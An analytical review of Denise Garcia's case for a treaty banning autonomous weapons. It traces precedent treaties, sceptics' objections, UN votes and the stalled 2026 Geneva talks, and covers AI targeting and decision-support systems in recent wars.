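Drafters have dealt with such disputes before by putting a simple prohibition at the front of a treaty and the compromises in its definitions. The cluster munitions treaty forbids the weapons "under any circumstances", but its definition exempts some shells that scatter a few self-guided charges, partly because Australia wanted to keep its own. *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, finds no single earlier treaty that could serve as a model, but argues that existing law has ample material for a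 new one. Human Rights Watch recommends a treaty that preserves meaningful human control over the use of force and prohibits weapons that lack it.

A ban on delegation would still not cover some dangerous uses of AI. In February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite an investigation that traced the strike to an AI targeting platform whose outdated data still listed the school as a military site. On their account, people were involved in the decision but in effect deferred to the software. Whether Garcia's rule would have forbidden the strike depends on how strictly a treaty defines meaningful control.

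### Three proposals for reaching a treaty

In the 2017 essay, Garcia wanted the Red Cross to endorse a ban because she thought its stances against landmines, cluster bombs and nuclear weapons had shown its "enormous moral clout". In those campaigns, however, the Red Cross could point to people the weapons had already injured. It would have had to oppose autonomous weapons before they had injured many people, if any.

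She also wanted to move the negotiations to a forum that decides by majority, and this is where precedent supports her most strongly. In 2007, governments frustrated by the consensus rule moved negotiations on cluster munitions out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Wan and colleagues identify four differences in the new talks: states committed to a shared goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included civil society groups. By their count, 111 states signed the resulting treaty. Human Rights Watch draws similar lessons from the treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons, which governments also negotiated elsewhere.

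Garcia's last proposal was that France or another permanent member of the Security Council should champion the ban. This had less precedent, since Canada led the effort on landmines and Norway led on cluster munitions. A permanent member's leadership would have made it harder to dismiss the treaty as a pact among countries with nothing to give up. But France was an unlikely candidate, because it preferred a political declaration and was adding autonomy to its weapons.

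### AI as a general-purpose technology

Sceptics of arms control object that AI has so many civilian uses that it is exceptionally hard to control. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and liken a pledge of "no AI" in war to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". Their later article on the same subject (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

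Garcia, however, proposed to ban autonomous weapons, not AI as a whole. States have often restricted one use of a general technology while leaving the rest alone, as they did with lasers and with the chemistry behind poison gas. Scharre and Lamberth add that the old rules on submarines and aircraft failed because commanders could not follow them without putting their own forces at risk, not because governments were unable to define a submarine or an aeroplane. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, for example, risked being rammed.

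Garcia also reports assurances from technology companies that a prohibition would not hold back civilian AI. Clearpath, a Canadian robotics firm, promised in 2014 not to build killer robots. The remaining objection is that when many countries and companies can build a weapon, many must comply, and a ban covering only the few firms willing to make promises would achieve little.

### Military value and cheating

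Governments also give up more when they renounce a useful weapon. Frank Sauer, who co-wrote *How not to stop the killer robots*, accepts that they find the military value of autonomy hard to forgo, particularly while arms control in general is in decline. He still favours regulation because he thinks the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the benefits. That is a long-term judgement, and commanders preparing for a war in the near future may not share it.

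Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a harsher version of the objection, arguing that China favours arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and knows that American courts and officials would hold the United States to its promises. Their argument is a good reason to demand verification, but verification has become rare. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

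States that distrust each other can still reach agreements, though. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes Cold War treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed, while they were bitter rivals, to prevent accidental war and limit the arms race. But those treaties were between two governments, and at least thirteen states were adding autonomy to their weapons in 2017.

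Fear of retaliation can also restrain states where inspectors cannot, as it did with gas in the Second World War, and it might do the same for autonomous weapons. If a software update is enough to remove human control from a weapon, a state can easily break the ban, and its rivals can easily respond by doing the same. That could deter violations in peacetime, or it could make the ban collapse within days of the first one.

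### A treaty without the major powers

Adopting a treaty by vote prevents a single state from blocking it, but does not make the United States, Russia or China sign. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2022) argues that a treaty would change norms even in states that refuse to join at first.

The record partly supports this reply. According to Scharre and Lamberth, members of the mine treaty had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines by 2022. The United States did not join, but in 2014 it pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. No member of the cluster munitions treaty had used the weapons, but three non-members had: Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia.

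These norms weaken when members feel threatened. Finland suggested in 2014 that it might leave the mine treaty, and in 2025 it gave notice that it would, as did Poland and the three Baltic states. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, probably sooner, since the countries outside it would include those with the most advanced weapons. It could still stop many governments from buying such weapons and make exporting them less respectable, but it would do much less to prevent the race between great powers that Garcia fears most.

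### Autonomy already in use

Garcia warned in 2017 that "we may soon pass the tipping point for a preventive prohibition", citing Iron Dome as one reason. In Northeastern Global News' *Military AI* (2023), she named Iron Dome as an example of military AI already deployed, but still called for treaties and specific bans. Bode and Huelss also caution against treating autonomous weapons as science fiction, because features that armed forces have added one by one already affect security policy.

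Whether prevention comes too late depends on what the treaty prohibits. Iron Dome fires at rockets, so a ban on delegating the decision to kill people might not cover it. A ban on all force without meaningful human control might include it, and would then require Israel to give up a system that protects its cities. States could avoid this problem with a two-tier approach described by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, in which they would prohibit some autonomous weapons and set limits and requirements for the rest.

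The ban on expanding bullets shows that states can also prohibit a weapon after armies have started to use it. Garcia's proposal could therefore still work if autonomous weapons were already in use, but agreement would be harder to reach because governments will want exceptions for the systems they own.

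## Reception and the record since 2018

Garcia's 2018 article seems to have had little direct influence on later scholarship. Researchers who cite Garcia on autonomous weapons tend to choose other works. Rosert and Sauer, for example, discussed Garcia's 2016 article. *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari's opening essay for a forum on AI in international relations, cites Garcia's 2015 *Foreign Affairs* essay for the point that the world needs rules on military AI to avoid an arms race, but it does not cite the 2018 article. Citation counts can also mislead, because the forum's other two references to "Garcia" are to Eugenio Garcia, a Brazilian diplomat who wrote its closing essay.

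The forum does take up the question in Garcia's title, whether AI changes world politics, though not in reply to her. Baele and Bukhari agree that campaigners and sympathetic governments have begun the kind of effort that often produces a new norm. But they call the results so far "almost fruitless" and blame disputes over definitions, the difficulty of enforcement, and governments that work to dilute any rule. In their view, AI has mostly reinforced the existing pattern, in which the powers with a technological lead decide what diplomacy achieves. This is compatible with Garcia's fear that the rules on force will weaken, which could happen while the same states remain dominant, but it is harder to reconcile with her hope that scientists and campaigners can bring about the remedy.

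In another essay in the forum, Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen criticise much of the writing on AI and war for reasoning from what the technology could do, without evidence of how armed forces use it. They add that phrases such as "killer robots" encourage simplification. They do not mention Garcia, but her predictions of 2016 and 2017 also relied largely on what the technology could do, and at the time she had little evidence of military use to draw on.

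### From a ban to governing military AI

Garcia kept working on the subject. In 2019 she and Justin Haner published an article on the countries leading autonomous weapons development, and in 2021 she wrote a short piece for *Nature*, "Stop the emerging AI cold war". She published a book, *The AI Military Race*, in 2023.

The book keeps the central demand. Allison Pytlak, who reviewed it for Global Policy, took its main call to action to be a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons. Garcia still objects to delegating the decision to kill to an algorithm, and she does not regard every military use of AI as a problem. What changed is the theory around the demand. "Preventive security governance" gave way to "common good governance", in which governments and other groups work together to create public goods that benefit everyone. Garcia lists five requirements for the cooperation this would take:

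- authoritative knowledge
- precautionary frameworks
- communities of experts
- advocacy networks that cross borders
- cooperation to promote urgency

Her models now include agreements on the ozone layer, the oceans and outer space as well as weapons treaties.

When the book came out, the campaign against autonomous weapons already met most of the five requirements on this list, with experts, activists and a widely shared sense of urgency. It lacked the consent of the states that build the weapons, which is not one of the requirements.

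Pytlak praises Garcia's inside view of the negotiations and finds that Garcia acknowledges opposing positions. Pytlak also finds the book repetitive in places, and too narrow for readers who want a wider account of AI in armed forces. The review is favorable overall, but Pytlak is sympathetic to the campaign for a ban, having once sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

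Garcia's latest work extends well beyond autonomous weapons. She is a member of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military, which published its guidance, *Responsible by Design*, in 2025. In the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Garcia (2026) concentrates on decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. A person still makes the decision, so these systems fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon she used in 2017.

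She nevertheless expects them to do much of the same damage. If software gives a commander less time to act, the commander is more likely to accept its recommendation without checking it carefully. Rivals then speed up their own systems to avoid falling behind, which leaves both sides less time to notice a mistake. Responsibility becomes harder to assign, states go to war more readily, and the legal limits on force weaken. In nuclear command, a false alarm could prompt a launch, and a government that doubts its ability to retaliate may feel pressure to strike first.

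Her remedies have changed too. She proposes a framework of confidence-building measures, transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight by a range of groups, but not a prohibition. This may only be because advisory software is much harder to ban than a weapon. But Anderson and Waxman, who oppose a ban, also favoured gradual work on shared standards, and Garcia has moved some way towards them on this part of the problem. She still thinks voluntary principles are too weak on their own because nobody penalises a country that ignores them.

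### The Red Cross and the General Assembly

In 2017 Garcia wanted the Red Cross to endorse a ban. She also wanted the negotiations to move to a forum that decides by majority vote, with France or another permanent member of the Security Council leading them.

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross came close to Garcia's position by calling for new binding rules. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. This was narrower than Garcia's proposal, since it could allow a system that only shoots down rockets. By November 2026 the committee wanted states to draft the rules within a year, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, described letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions as "a moral red line" that better technology would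 not remove.

The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, took up the issue but did not take over the negotiations. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 states in favour, four against and 11 abstaining. Garcia calls this a breakthrough but gives the vote as 164 in favour, which was the count at the committee stage. Support then held up well. A second resolution received 166 votes in December 2024, and the figure for 2026 was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In November 2024, 165 states also backed a separate resolution on military AI in general, with two against.

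These votes are good evidence that most governments are worried, but weaker evidence that they would accept a ban, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and a state can support one without giving up much. The negotiations stayed in Geneva, under the consensus rule that Garcia had blamed for the 2017 failure.

Garcia has become more cautious about moving negotiations out of Geneva. In her 2026 chapter, she notes that the General Assembly could act by a two-thirds majority and would include more countries, but that the major military powers might then stay away.

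### Geneva, autumn 2026

On 5 September 2026, nearly nine years after the expert group's first meeting, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapon systems. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, calls it a first step towards treaty talks. The governments did not publish the text straight away. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

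On 22 October, 50 states that supported the treaty then asked the coming review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to open negotiations based on the text. Led by Ireland, they proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*, names France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico among the 50.

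Garcia's last proposal came closest to success when France signed the statement. France had preferred a political declaration in 2017, but by 2026 it was asking for negotiations on binding law. However, Ireland led the effort, and France's support did not lead the other permanent members to join. Britain did not sign the statement.

The conference ran from 16 to 20 November and into the following morning. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines.

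*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but NPR and the Associated Press describe the same outcome. Early in the week a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the plan in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. The majority then dropped the requirement for a protocol and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.

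Under the draft as it stood at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, which may or may not be binding.

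Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), also quotes Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, who thought the decision only postponed the problem for two years. Fihn's view is more convincing, because the parties had been discussing these weapons since 2014 and any one of them can still block a protocol in 2028.

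The result supports Garcia's diagnosis of 2017. Under majority voting, the plan for a binding protocol would probably have passed by the middle of the week, though the resulting treaty might not have restrained the countries that opposed it.

The number of supporting states hardly changed between 2017 and 2026, but the quality of the support did. Garcia counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding instrument in 2017. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) puts the number behind binding negotiations in 2026 at nearly 100, and the *Guardian* put it at more than 100. Much of the 2017 support rested on a bloc statement, whereas in 2026, 50 states put their names to a timetable. At least three of those states (France, Germany and Italy) were on Garcia's 2017 list of countries adding autonomy to their arsenals.

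### The United States, Russia, India and China

The United States wants each government to control its own weapons in line with international humanitarian law, and the Pentagon has set up a working group on autonomous weapons. The American position is close to what it was in 2017, although the United States is now willing to discuss voluntary guidelines.

Russia is the firmest opponent. According to Løvold, delegates heard in the corridors that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. That would explain why none of the majority's concessions satisfied it.

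India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In September 2026, Lex International listed India, the United States, Russia and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

China's position is less clear. It abstained on the 2023 resolution, and Lex International did not list it among the main opponents. In 2022 it proposed prohibiting only weapons that combined extreme features, including that nobody could stop them after launch. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so this ban would restrict China very little, and it would address almost none of Garcia's concerns.

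### Autonomous weapons in use

News reports often treat every drone as an autonomous weapon. Deen, for example, describes the growing use of "autonomous weapons — particularly drones" in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. Most of these drones have a human operator, so the number of drones in a war is a poor measure of how often software chooses the targets.

Evidence that software has chosen a target and attacked it without human approval is thin. AFP states that countries are already using weapons capable of this, but an army can use such a weapon and still have a person approve each strike. Activists cited by the Associated Press say that drones have struck independently in "some select instances" but that there has been no widespread rollout. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it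 did not establish that one had picked out and killed a person by itself. Such cases are hard to confirm because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or software chose the target, and armies have reasons to keep quiet or to boast.

Strikes with a person in charge are far better documented. On the Ukrainian front, a pilot may pick out a vehicle on a video feed and lock on to it. Software then steers the drone over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because the pilot has chosen the particular target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but it is close to one. If the software could also search an area and recognise vehicles, the army could leave out the pilot's choice. NPR reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that people remain in control, "albeit very remotely".

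AI that only informs or recommends is also in regular use. Baele and Bukhari cite a 2022 report that AI models were searching intercepted Russian army communications for information useful to Ukrainian forces. The strike on the school in Minab showed that such systems can contribute to a disaster even though they don't fire weapons.

This record gives Garcia's prediction of an arms race the most support. Governments are adding autonomy to weapons while they argue about rules, and Russia and the United States have both fought to remain free to add it. The race also extends beyond the great powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute warns that criminal groups and individuals can buy or build some autonomous weapons, which makes a treaty among states less likely to contain them.

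Her prediction that autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to go to war remains largely untested. The war in Ukraine is poor evidence because Russia invaded in 2022 with a large conventional army, and both sides have accepted heavy losses. Nobody can attribute the decision to invade to a belief that machines would be lost instead of soldiers. These wars also do not test her expectation that states would use the weapons mostly outside armed conflict, especially in law enforcement.

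The evidence on norms is mixed. According to UN figures cited by NPR, drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. This fits Garcia's argument that drones have weakened the protection of civilians, but people were directing those drones, so the figure is not evidence that autonomy makes matters worse. The General Assembly votes show that most governments still object to handing the decision to a machine, though widespread use of autonomous weapons has not yet tested those objections.

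In most of the known strikes, a person chose or approved the target, and investigators can in principle find out who. The responsibility vacuum that Garcia described in 2016 would arise only if nobody had made that choice. Minab suggests a more immediate version of the problem, in which a commander formally approves a strike but relies on software that nobody has properly checked. Garcia's recent work deals with this kind of problem.

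Garcia also warned in 2017 that the tipping point for a preventive prohibition might come soon. If the activists are right that independent strikes have occurred only a few times, she was somewhat early, and states could still have banned the weapons before armies came to depend on them. The Geneva decision allows at least two more years of deployment before any rule exists.
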